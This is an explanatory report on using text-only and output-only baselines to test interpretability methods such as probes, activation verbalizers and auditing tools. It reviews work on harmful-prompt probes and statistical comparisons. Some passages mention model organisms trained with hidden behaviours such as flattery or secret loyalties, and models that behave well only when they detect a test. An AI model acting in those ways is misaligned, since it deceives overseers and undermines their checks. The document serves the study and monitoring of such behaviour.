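# Input-only and output-only baselines as controls for interpretability claims

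## What are input-only and output-only baselines?

Interpretability research tries to explain a neural network by examining what happens inside it. In this setting, a baseline is a predictor that attempts the same task as an interpretability method without access to the model's internals. An input-only baseline uses only the text given to the model. An output-only baseline uses only what the model produced, such as its answers or the probabilities it assigned to words. Researchers run these baselines as controls because a method meant to reveal something about a model's internals should outperform them.

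Detecting harmful requests is a simple example. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained small classifiers on the internal states of several open language models to separate malicious prompts from benign ones. Accuracy stayed above 98% on held-out prompts from the same datasets. They then gave the same training and test prompts to Naive Bayes, a simple statistical method that counts words and short word sequences without using a language model. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was above 95% for most pairs of datasets. This is likely because the two classes use visibly different vocabularies in most harmful-request datasets, as Tsatsos (2026) notes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, so a classifier can score well by spotting keywords. High accuracy from a classifier trained on internal states therefore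 doesn't by itself show that it has found a representation of harmful intent.

### Where the idea comes from

The same kind of control had earlier exposed a problem in natural language inference, where a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. The hypothesis alone should not be enough to decide. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained an off-the-shelf text classifier on hypotheses with the premises removed. It labeled 67% of the Stanford dataset SNLI correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. Crowd workers had written the hypotheses to fit requested labels, and their writing habits left clues to those labels. Words like "nobody" and "never" signaled contradictions, and half of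 all hypotheses with twelve or more tokens were neutral.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on ten datasets. Their classifier got 69% on SNLI and beat the most-common-label rule on six of the ten. On one dataset it beat the best published system, 86.6% to 80.6%. On the other four it did no better than the most-common-label rule, so the control can also provide evidence that the hypothesis alone doesn't predict a dataset's labels.

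Full systems could still use the premise even when a premise-blind baseline scored well. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into examples that their premise-blind classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three full systems scored 93.4% on the first part and 72.7% on the second, so it was doing some inference, though less than its overall score of 86.5% suggested. Interpretability baselines apply the same logic but withhold the activations instead of the premise.

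### The methods under test

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which computes a vector, often several thousand numbers long, for every token (a word or part of one). These vectors are called activations, or hidden states. Several of the methods below use a second model, so this report uses "target model" for the one the researcher wants to learn about.

A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to predict a label, such as "harmful". A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, then sums the results and adds an offset. Researchers first used probes to diagnose what information each layer holds, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how probes were later adapted into safety monitors that need little compute.

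An activation verbalizer is a language model that turns another model's activations into ordinary language. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests several methods, including Patchscopes, which copies an activation into a running model next to a prompt such as "The name of the city is" and collects the continuation. Other verbalizers need training. Activation oracles are language models fine-tuned to accept activations and answer questions about them (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, *Activation Oracles*, 2025). *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces natural language autoencoders, which pair a verbalizer with a second network that must rebuild the original activation from the description.

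A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features. A person or a language model then describes each feature based on the text that activates it. Attribution methods score how much each part of the input, or each training example, contributed to an output. Gradient-based methods calculate how much the output would change if the input changed slightly.

Auditing tools help a human or AI investigator find a model's hidden behaviors. Researchers usually test these tools on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known hidden behavior. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 model organisms covering 14 behaviors, such as flattery or secret geopolitical loyalties. They had an AI agent investigate each model and submit ten guesses about its hidden behavior. Black-box tools only prompt the target model and sample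 its outputs, while white-box tools read or alter its internals.

All five kinds of method are meant to provide privileged information, which Li and colleagues define as information that someone can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not through black-box access.

### Scoring the comparison

Most of the comparisons use one of two metrics. AUROC (AUC in some papers) is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a detector gives three harmful prompts the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two harmless prompts 0.6 and 0.2. The harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six possible harmful-harmless pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC doesn't require a cut-off score, and it isn't inflated when one class is much more common than the other. If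 90% of prompts are harmless, a detector that calls everything harmless has 90% accuracy but an AUROC of 0.5.

Uplift is the improvement that a tool gives over the same predictor or auditor without the tool. If a language model reading the prompt reaches an AUROC of 0.80, and the same model with activations added reaches 0.83, the uplift is 0.03. Compared with guessing, which has an AUROC of 0.50, the second system is 0.33 better, but the model gets 0.30 of that from the prompt alone.

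For auditors, uplift is usually measured as a change in success rate. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an auditing game in which auditors found a model's hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% of the time without it, an uplift of at least nine percentage points. Uplift can also be negative. The AuditBench agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access, but in 22.3% when it also had a tool that pushes the target model's activations toward honesty.

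### The ladder of baselines

The table runs roughly from the weakest baseline to the strongest.

| Baseline | What it receives | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Text length, word counts | The input text, reduced to counts | Input-only |
| Trained text classifier | The input text | Input-only |
| Language model as reader | The prompt, or the prompt and the response | Input-only or transcript-only |
| Probe on another model | A different model's activations for the same text | Cross-model |
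| Answers and token probabilities | What the target emits for that input | Output-only |
| Black-box questioning | The target's replies to further prompts | Output-only, with new queries |

Word-count classifiers usually rely on TF-IDF, which counts how often each word occurs in a text and gives less weight to words that occur in most texts. N-gram versions count short sequences of words or characters. The choice of features affects how strong the baseline is. Tsatsos compared baselines on XSTest, a set of prompts whose safe half deliberately contains alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"). Prompt length alone reached an AUROC of 0.508, single words 0.679 and character sequences 0.728. A probe compared only with prompt length would have been measured against a baseline close to chance, which is 0.5.

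The baseline also has to be given the right text. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that decide whether to intervene or abstain, compares probes with TF-IDF on the prompt. The probes do only modestly better before the model reasons but much better afterward, and the paper concludes that reasoning adds decision information that can't be recovered from the prompt. That conclusion is reasonable but limited, because by then the model has written down its reasoning, and a classifier given that text as well would be a much stronger baseline.

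The next step up is a trained text classifier, usually a language model fine-tuned on labeled examples, which can pick up on phrasing and context that word counts miss. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) instead uses a separate embedding model, which takes less compute than fine-tuning. The embedding model turns a passage into 3,072 numbers, and the paper fits the same kind of classifier to those numbers as to the activations. The text stops at the exact character where the activation was taken, and the probe has to beat the better of two text versions. The paper claims only an advantage over those particular text predictors, since a stronger one might still find the answer in the text.

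A language model can also serve as the reader without any training. Li and colleagues give the verbalizer the original input and the question as plain text instead of activations. When the verbalizer and target are copies of the same model, this isolates what the activations add. It also guards against text inversion, in which a verbalizer reconstructs the nearby text from an activation and answers from that. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes this as a confound. When the output also matters, the reader gets the whole transcript. In a setup described on its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic shows a predictor agent a transcript and a claim that some edit to the prompt would change the target's behavior. The agent judges whether the claim is true, and some versions also have a tool that reads activations.

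How well readers like these perform depends on how much effort goes into them. In *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), probes for harmful prompts beat much larger language models acting as monitors, as well as the smaller guard models (models trained to screen prompts). The paper cautions that the outside models had no fine-tuning on that kind of data and little tuning of their instructions.

A cross-model probe reads activations from a model other than the one being studied. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) uses such probes to test whether a model's hidden states hold private information about whether its answer will be correct. One probe was trained on the target model's hidden states for a question, and others were trained on different models' hidden states for the same question. Every probe predicted whether the target would answer correctly. Topic and difficulty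 are available to any model that processes the question, so only an advantage for the probe trained on the target's own states, which the paper calls the premium gap, counts as evidence of private information.

Token probabilities are an easily forgotten baseline. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports that every model it examines gives grammatical sentences higher average probability than their ungrammatical counterparts. A probe for grammaticality might therefore be tracking probability, which is available without examining the model's internals. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) adds the sentence's log-probability to such a probe and finds no consistent improvement. The probe could still be tracking probability, however, because the same paper shows that hidden states already contain much of the log-probability,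 so comparing the probe with probability alone is more informative.

In black-box questioning, the researcher can ask the target new questions, including why it answered as it did. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, then gave an agent ten example decisions and had it predict the rest. One baseline used only the ten examples. Another began the target's reply with the target's own answer and the word "because", then let the target continue for ten tokens. Each white-box tool ran on the same ten queries, so no method had the advantage of extra queries.

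The upper rungs are only roughly ordered. Token probabilities may contain almost no information about one property and nearly all of it about another, and a cross-model probe is not given the target model's reply.

### Null controls

A null control runs the same method with its source of signal destroyed. Researchers replace the network's weights with random ones, shuffle the labels, or swap the direction they found in activation space for a random or unrelated one. If the result barely changes, the method was not responding to what the model had learned. Input-only and output-only baselines instead test whether researchers needed the model's internals to get the result.

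The harmful-prompt probe would easily pass a null control but barely beat an input-only baseline. Trained on shuffled labels, it should do no better than guessing on new prompts, but the word-count classifier would still nearly match the probe trained on the real labels. *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (2025) trains probes to recognize the genre of a text, then repeats them on a copy of the model with random parameters. It argues that a better score on the real model would rule out spurious correlation. That seems too strong, because training may simply make telltale words easier for a probe to detect. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports both shuffled-label results and a TF-IDF classifier for probes that track the state of file locks. The classifier averaged 0.77 in balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) against 0.79 for the probes, a gap that could be chance.

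Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the best-known null control for probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They worried that a flexible enough probe can learn a task by itself from any activations that preserve the input. They tested probes for part-of-speech tagging, with 45 possible tags, on activations from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it occurred. Unlike fully shuffled labels, these can be learned, but only by memorizing which word has which tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

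A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Their accuracy on real tags was nearly the same, but the second probe could memorize arbitrary tags almost as well as it learned real ones. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy by a tenth of a point and raised selectivity to 16.6. Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently, with the first layer slightly ahead on accuracy (97.2% to 96.6%) and the second ahead on selectivity (31.4 to 26.0).

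*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that, because control labels are random, only the probe can be responsible for learning them. Its prompting-based probe reached 74% on a control task, which made it look like the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), takes high selectivity to mean that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". Perhaps it does, but a property encoded in the activations can also be plain from the text.

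Researchers still use control tasks, adapting them to the shortcut they want to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Patching earlier states succeeds more often, so a probe could score well just by working out a state's position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. Selectivity against the second control, measured as a difference in AUROC, averaged 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, so position alone cannot explain the probes' performance. These controls do not test whether a reader of the same written reasoning could make the same predictions.

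## What does it show when a baseline matches the method?

In the harmful-prompt example, a probe scored above 98% on held-out prompts and a word-count classifier came close. Whether that matters depends on which of three claims the probe's score is supposed to support:

- The activations contain information about whether a prompt is harmful.
- The probe is useful for detecting harmful prompts.
- The probe reveals something specific to this model, such as an internal representation of harmful intent.

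The claim that activations contain information about the label still holds when a baseline matches the probe, because the probe predicted the labels of new prompts from activations alone. It is a weak claim, though, because activations preserve nearly everything in the text, including the words that give away the label.

Whether a probe is still useful when a baseline matches it depends on how much compute the baseline needs. If the baseline is a fine-tuned language model reading the prompt, the probe may still be the better monitor, because the target model computes its activations anyway and a linear probe adds very little arithmetic. If the baseline is Naive Bayes, this advantage mostly disappears, because counting words also takes little compute. A developer would then have to choose on other grounds, such as how well each detector handles unfamiliar kinds of prompt.

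When a baseline matches the method, the score is no evidence that the model represents harmful intent, because someone who has never seen the model could have produced the same score. The model may still represent harmful intent, but showing that would take a different experiment. Li and colleagues make a similar point about activation verbalizers. If a reader of the input text can answer the test questions, the test can show whether the target model lost information about its input, but not whether it added knowledge of its own.

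The same reasoning applies to baselines that read the output. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) finds that a classifier using ten features of the visible answer matched or beat probes on hidden states. It concludes that researchers can't establish that a model "knows more than it shows" without first ruling out such cues.

### What activations can add to the text

Text baselines are a serious threat to interpretability claims when the label is a fact about the world, such as a word's part of speech or whether a statement is true. The reason follows from information theory in three steps.

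1. With fixed weights, the same text always produces the same activations, so the activations are a function of the text.
2. Applying a function to data can't add information about anything else. This is the data-processing inequality. If X is the text, H the activations and T the label, then I(T; H) ≤ I(T; X), where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other.
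3. If no two texts produce the same activations, the text is in principle recoverable from them. Nothing has been lost either, and the two quantities are equal.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda et al., 2020) proved this equality for the language model BERT, assuming that every activation vector is unique. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) later proved a version of that assumption for standard decoder-only transformers, the usual design for chatbots. It showed that two different prompts can produce the same final activation only at exceptional weight settings. Random initialization has zero probability of producing such settings, and ordinary gradient descent doesn't reach them. Billions of comparisons on six models found no two prompts with the same activation. Someone could still create such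 a pair deliberately, for instance by giving two words identical embeddings, and the proof doesn't cover models whose numbers have been rounded to save memory.

Recovering the text can also be practical. Given the activations for every token at one layer, the algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues tries vocabulary items until one reproduces the first activation, then repeats this for each subsequent token. They leave open how to recover the text efficiently from the last activation alone. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise describes the difficulty as computational, since only one text fits.

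Activations therefore add nothing for someone who has the text and already knows exactly how texts relate to labels. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would teach us about language and not about the model's representations. Their own experiments illustrate that real probes are far from perfect. They compared how much information about parts of speech they could extract from BERT's activations and from fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context, in eleven languages. In theory, BERT's activations contain at least as much of this information as fastText's vectors, but the measured gain from using BERT was negative in six languages. In Turkish, it was −4.2% of the total uncertainty about the part-of-speech tags. They attribute this to the difficulty of training probes on limited data, and recommend studying how easy information is to extract.

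### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) offers a way to measure this. Its opening example is a set of intercepted, encrypted messages. By the standard definition of information, the messages are highly informative about the enemy's plans because unlimited computation would decrypt them, but they are nearly worthless to anyone without that computing power.

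Their definition therefore starts with a family of allowed predictors, such as all linear classifiers. Usable information is the lowest average loss the family can achieve without the input, minus the lowest it can achieve with the input. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the correct label. If the family includes every possible predictor, the result is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, computation can create usable information. For example, decrypting a message gives a human reader much more usable information without increasing the mutual information.

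Suppose half of a set of prompts are harmful, so that guessing gives a loss of 1 bit per prompt. The best linear classifier on word counts reduces the loss to 0.4 bits, and the best linear probe on activations reduces it to 0.1. The word counts then provide 0.6 bits of usable information and the activations 0.9, so the model's processing has made another 0.3 bits usable by a linear classifier. A fine-tuned language model reading the same prompts might also reach 0.1 bits, which would eliminate the activations' advantage. Whether activations provide more usable information than the text therefore depends on which classifier is applied to the text.

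This also covers facts that the text implies but doesn't state. For example, a prompt may name an athlete whose sport the target model learned in training. A reader who has never heard of the athlete could get the sport from the activations. A reader with the target's knowledge could infer it from the name alone, so Li and colleagues add the condition that the text-only reader and the target have similar knowledge.

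Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extend usable information to measure what activations add to a baseline. The common practice is to score one probe on the activations and another on the baseline, then subtract the baseline's score. They point out that this can fail badly. Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so word identity alone predicts most tags. If a representation encoded only the exceptions, a probe on it would score below the word baseline and the difference would be negative, even though the representation contains exactly what the baseline lacks.

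Conditional probing instead trains one probe on the baseline features joined to the activations, and another on the baseline features joined to a vector of zeros. The difference in the probes' performance measures what the activations add to the baseline. This difference doesn't grow when the activations repeat information already in the baseline, or shrink when they omit it.

The correction noticeably changed one of their results. For parts of speech in ELMo, subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the first contextual layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. The gap between the layers shrank from 0.04 bits to 0.02, so about half of the second layer's apparent deficit was information that the word itself already supplied. In RoBERTa, part-of-speech information also lasted into deeper layers than subtraction had indicated, but conditional probing made no difference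 for named entities or sentiment.

A conditional gain should also be compared with the largest gain possible, which is sometimes small. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls the score available from a chosen set of simple inputs the floor, the score available from the full input the ceiling, and the gap between them the headroom. One experiment used small transformers trained to pool the results of simulated studies, which requires inferring how much the studies' true effects differ. On a new kind of data, the conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31 (in R², the share of variance explained), but the headroom also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The activations provided about 95% of the available gain in both cases, so the drop does not show that the representation broke down. When the headroom is close to zero, a tie between probe and baseline is almost guaranteed, so it is very weak evidence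 about the model.

### When the label is the model's own behavior

The information argument changes when researchers want to predict what the target model will do. Suppose an auditor knows that a model recommends either every black car or every car under $50,000, but not which. If the text describes a black car at $60,000, the auditor can only guess from the text alone whether the model will recommend it. Models with the two rules have different weights, so they process this text differently, and a tool that shows whether color or price drives the decision would settle the question. The activations are still a function of the text once the weights are fixed, but the auditor doesn't know the weights, and the activations are evidence about them.

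The auditor could also just ask the model about that car. What matters for an interpretability tool is how much it adds to the questions already asked. Zhong and colleagues put a limit on this with Proposition 1 of the *Pando* paper, which uses five symbols:

- D is the transcript of queries and the model's answers.
- V is any explanation that the auditor has got the model to give.
- W is the output of a white-box tool.
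- X is a new input.
- Y is the model's yes-or-no answer to X.

Let A(D,V) be the accuracy of the best possible predictor that sees D, V and X, and A(D,V,W) the accuracy of the best one that also sees W. Then

0 ≤ A(D,V,W) − A(D,V) ≤ √( ½ · I(Y; W | D,V,X) ).

The term I(Y; W | D,V,X) is conditional mutual information, which is how much W reduces uncertainty about Y, on average, when D, V and X are already known. It is measured here in nats, and learning the result of a fair coin flip provides about 0.693 nats.

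The left-hand inequality holds because a predictor can ignore W. For the right-hand one, let p be the probability of "yes" given D, V and X. The best predictor chooses the likelier answer and is right with probability ½ + |p − ½|. Seeing W changes p to p′, so the average gain in accuracy can't exceed the average of |p′ − p|. By Pinsker's inequality, |p′ − p| is at most the square root of half the KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the new and old probabilities. Averaged over all cases, that divergence is the conditional mutual information. The bound follows because the average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average (Jensen's inequality).

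If W provides 0.005 nats, the best achievable accuracy can rise by at most √0.0025 = 0.05, or five percentage points. A gain that large is possible when the auditor would otherwise be guessing. For example, a tool that moves the probability of "yes" from 50% to 55% or 45%, equally often, provides almost exactly 0.005 nats and raises accuracy from 50% to 55%.

In other cases the bound is loose. Suppose the auditor is already 90% sure of "yes", and the tool moves this to 85% or 95% equally often. The tool then provides about 0.0145 nats of information, for which the bound allows an accuracy gain of up to 8.5 points. The actual gain is zero, because the auditor says "yes" either way. So a tie in accuracy doesn't prove that the tool's output was uninformative. The better-informed probabilities would give a lower log loss.

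The bound is most useful when W adds no information beyond the transcript. This happens when the model has already stated its true rule, and then no tool can improve on the best reading of the transcript. An auditor with a tool may still beat one who never asked the model for an explanation, but only by finding what asking would also have revealed. Zhong and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder.

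The proposition applies to the best possible predictors, not to the language-model agents that the paper tested. A real agent can gain more than the bound allows if the tool's output helps it notice a pattern it had missed in D. The agent in *Pando* had some room for such a gain, since it scored 75.0% when given only the ten examples, while a majority vote over decision trees consistent with those examples scored 77.1%. An agent can also do worse with a tool if it misreads the output.

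### What a tie or a win leaves open

Two predictors with equal scores may use different cues. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which examines language-model judges that locate errors in records of agents' work, notes that a successful baseline on part of the input shows only that a cue exists. To test whether a judge uses the cue, the paper moves the cue and leaves the error in place, so any change in the judge's answer must come from the cue. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) takes a similar approach to natural language inference, building on an earlier proposal to use altered examples to check whether full-input models really ignore the premise. The equivalent test for a harmful-prompt probe would replace the alarming words and keep the intent. If the probe's output stays the same and the word counter's changes, the two use different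 cues despite their equal scores on the original data.

Beating a baseline can be just as misleading if the baseline is weak. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) constructs a small dataset in which one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis jointly determine the label. Word A with B means entailment, A with F means contradiction, and A with D means neutral. Other premise words pair with B, D and F differently. Either sentence alone leaves all three labels equally likely, so both partial-input baselines perform at chance. A classifier that sees both sentences can label every example correctly without doing any inference.

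They found a milder version in real data. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 70.1% on SNLI. Adding only the last noun of the premise, which would tell a human almost nothing, raised the score to 74.6%. That gain amounts to solving 15% of the "hard" examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had failed.

Interpretability baselines usually receive the whole text, but a simple one may be unable to combine information from different parts of it. A linear classifier on word counts adds up separate evidence from each word, so it can't fully learn the code-word rule. A linear probe on activations might learn it, because the model's earlier layers may already have combined the words. The probe would then outperform the classifier even though the text alone determines the label.

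A very strong baseline can hide a real advantage of the method. Ashuach and colleagues found that probes on other models' activations often predicted a target model's correctness as well as probes on its own activations, partly because models tend to get the same questions right. On factual questions, probes on the target model's own activations did better only where the models disagreed.

### Comparing errors item by item

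*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of internal information only if it beats both a majority guess and a TF-IDF classifier on the question text. It reports the probe's peak accuracy minus the stronger baseline's. The rule is a sensible guard against overclaiming, but because it compares overall scores, it can miss a signal that complements the baseline. For example, if a text baseline and a probe each get 150 of 200 prompts right, the probe fails the rule even if it is right on some prompts that the baseline gets wrong.

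| | Baseline right | Baseline wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 120 | 30 |
| Probe wrong | 30 | 20 |

The probe and the baseline have the same accuracy, 75%, but on 60 of the 200 prompts only one of them is right. Choosing the correct answer whenever either gives it would get 180 prompts right, or 90%. If both had been right on 148 prompts, each alone on 2, and neither on 48, both accuracies would still be 75%, but choosing this way would reach only 76%, so the probe would add almost nothing to the baseline.

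Looking only at the prompts that the baseline got wrong would be misleading. The probe gets 30 of those 50 right, when guessing would get about 25. It also gets 30 prompts wrong that the baseline got right, so their overall accuracy is the same. *Auditing Failure Attribution* reports losses alongside gains for this reason.

Since no perfect referee exists, the practical step is to train a predictor on the baseline's features and the activations together, then compare it with the baseline alone on new prompts. This is conditional probing scored by accuracy. Suppose the result is:

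| | Baseline right | Baseline wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline plus probe right | 146 | 16 |
| Baseline plus probe wrong | 4 | 34 |

Accuracy has risen from 75% to 81%. The activations produced 16 fixes and 4 breaks, in the terms of *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), for a gain of (16 − 4)/200, or six percentage points. McNemar's test assesses whether such a gain could be due to chance. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) explains that the null hypothesis is that fixes and breaks are equally likely. The test does not use the 180 prompts on which the two predictions are both right or both wrong.

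*BACH* (2018), a report on a cancer-imaging competition, gives a common form of the test, which subtracts 1 from the difference between fixes and breaks, squares the result and divides by the total number of fixes and breaks. Here that is 11²/20 = 6.05. Values above 3.841 are significant at the 5% level, so the gain is unlikely to be luck. Treating 75% and 81% as results from two separate sets of 200 prompts would have made the gain look insignificant, since the difference would be only about 1.5 standard errors. The same accuracies can also fail the paired test. With 46 fixes and 34 breaks, they would again be 75% and 81%, but the statistic would be about 1.5, well below the threshold.

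A non-significant result is weak evidence of equality, especially on small test sets. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) gives an example with 500 test items and a true difference of two points between two models. McNemar's test would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time, and when it did, the observed difference would on average be nearly double the true one. When a paper runs many comparisons, some will also look significant by chance. Li and colleagues apply a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows.

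A clear gain from adding a probe to the baseline doesn't establish that the activations contain information missing from the text. The probe may have picked up a cue in the text that the baseline was too simple to find. Researchers can check by adding a stronger text classifier to the baseline instead of the probe. If that produces the same gain, the activations weren't needed to achieve it.

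## Do probes beat classifiers that read only the text?

Probes often beat classifiers that count words. A capable language model reading the same text is much harder to beat, and probes usually come close but win only some of the time. Both results depend heavily on whether the training data contained a shortcut the probe could learn.

### Harmful-prompt probes on unfamiliar text

The near-tie between harmful-prompt probes and Naive Bayes left it unclear whether the probes were responding to harmful intent or only to wording, so Wang and colleagues ran several further tests.

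They first tested probes on new datasets. They trained the probes on seven models with between 4 billion and 72 billion parameters, using ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset as the benign class and either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions as the harmful class. On new harmful prompts, accuracy fell to between 0% and 31% for HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43% for AdvBench. On new benign prompts from the Dolly dataset, it was still 79% to 95%. The probes labeled most unfamiliar prompts benign, whether or not they were harmful.

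A badly placed cutoff could cause some of this, because a probe might rank the new prompts correctly but give them all low scores. It can't explain everything, because the ForbiddenQuestions probe on Gemma-3-27B flagged 10.2% of the benign Dolly prompts and none of the HarmBench prompts. Any cutoff low enough to catch a HarmBench prompt would therefore also flag at least a tenth of Dolly. Six of the seven probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged a larger share of Dolly than of HarmBench, possibly because ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and HarmBench contain many commands. A probe could separate the training classes by telling questions from commands, which wouldn't help on HarmBench.

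In the next test, GPT-4o replaced the dangerous content in harmful prompts with harmless content of the same length and grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes on three models still labeled 63% to 92% of these rewrites harmful. This goes further than the Naive Bayes comparison because it shows that the probes can't have depended on dangerous nouns alone, and that the remaining phrasing was enough for a harmful label. However, some of the rewrites are not natural requests. GPT-4o was told to choose replacements that look or sound like the original words, with "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example.

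GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless rewrites, keeping their meaning but changing their structure. Accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%, which Wang and colleagues take as confirmation that the probes depend on instructional phrasing. The result fits that explanation, but it is weaker evidence than the accuracy suggests because the probes had already labeled most unfamiliar text benign, which is the correct label for every prompt in this test. Paraphrasing the original harmful prompts as well would show whether the probes could again tell harmful prompts from harmless ones or were just labeling unfamiliar text benign.

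The last test used the safe half of XSTest, which contains harmless questions with alarming words. The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of these questions, so they respond to vocabulary as well as phrasing.

| Test prompts | Correct label | Probe accuracy | Naive Bayes accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held out from the training datasets | Both | Above 98% | 84–100% |
| New harmful prompts | Harmful | 0–43% | Not reported |
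| New benign prompts | Benign | 79–95% | Not reported |
| Harmful prompts with the harm removed | Benign | 8–37% | Not reported |
| The same, paraphrased | Benign | 83–100% | Not reported |
| Safe prompts with alarming words | Benign | 20–60% | Not reported |

Tsatsos describes the paper as finding that word-count classifiers also failed on new data, but the 2025 version has no such result. Naive Bayes might have done better than the probes on some of these tests, such as the rewritten prompts, which no longer contained the dangerous nouns. The experiments show that the probes relied on shortcuts, but they don't show that Naive Bayes relied on the same ones.

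Probes on the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, already scored 94% to 98% on familiar prompts, so the later layers could add only a few points. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether a prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of prompts in each dataset. On HarmBench and AdvBench, asking the model was more accurate than using the probe trained on its activations by at least 56 percentage points. The models could evidently recognize harmful requests, but the probes had learned something else that separated the training classes.

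### Evaluation awareness and the choice of control

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell whether someone is testing it or using it for real. Safety researchers care about it because a model that recognizes tests might behave well only during them. Asking the model directly suggests that it is being tested, so *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) looked for the distinction in the activations of Llama-3.3-70B.

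They built probes from contrasting pairs of texts. In one example, a user asks whether the model knows it is being evaluated, and the assistant answers yes in one version and no in the other. The difference between the average activations for the two kinds of text gives a direction, and a new prompt's score is the average projection of its activations onto that direction. On a dataset of test and deployment prompts, the probe they chose for their later experiments reached an AUROC of 0.816. Prompt length alone reached 0.584, the number of special characters 0.598, and random directions with matching statistics 0.517.

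Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the probe has learned meaningful features of evaluation awareness and isn't just exploiting spurious correlations. Their controls show only that the probe does more than measure length or count special characters. Evaluation prompts can also differ from ordinary ones in topic, vocabulary, layout and other ways, and a classifier trained on counts of each word would have controlled for more of these differences. Their own reading of the highest- and lowest-scoring prompts also suggests that the probe responds to such differences. Prompts that it classified as tests often had more structure or formatting, and real user prompts scored as test-like when they contained benchmark-style math questions. The score of 0.816 is also somewhat inflated, because they used the same dataset to choose the probe's layer.

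*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) tested the effect of layout directly by independently varying whether a prompt comes from an evaluation or from ordinary use, and whether it has a benchmark's rigid format or a conversational one. The usual training data contains only benchmark questions in benchmark format and user messages in conversational format. Devbunova added the other two combinations by having a language model rewrite user messages as multiple-choice or structured word problems, and by taking opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue-reasoning test.

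A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the usual two combinations, classified 98.8% of the benchmark questions, 94.5% of the reformatted user messages, and none of the conversational test items as evaluation. Rewriting user messages in a formal academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the template, not to formality. Prompt length can't explain the result either, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the two training sets.

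Devbunova then trained a probe on all four combinations, so that format no longer predicted the label. The misclassification rate for reformatted user messages fell from 94.5% to 7.2%, and the new probe classified every conversational test item as evaluation.

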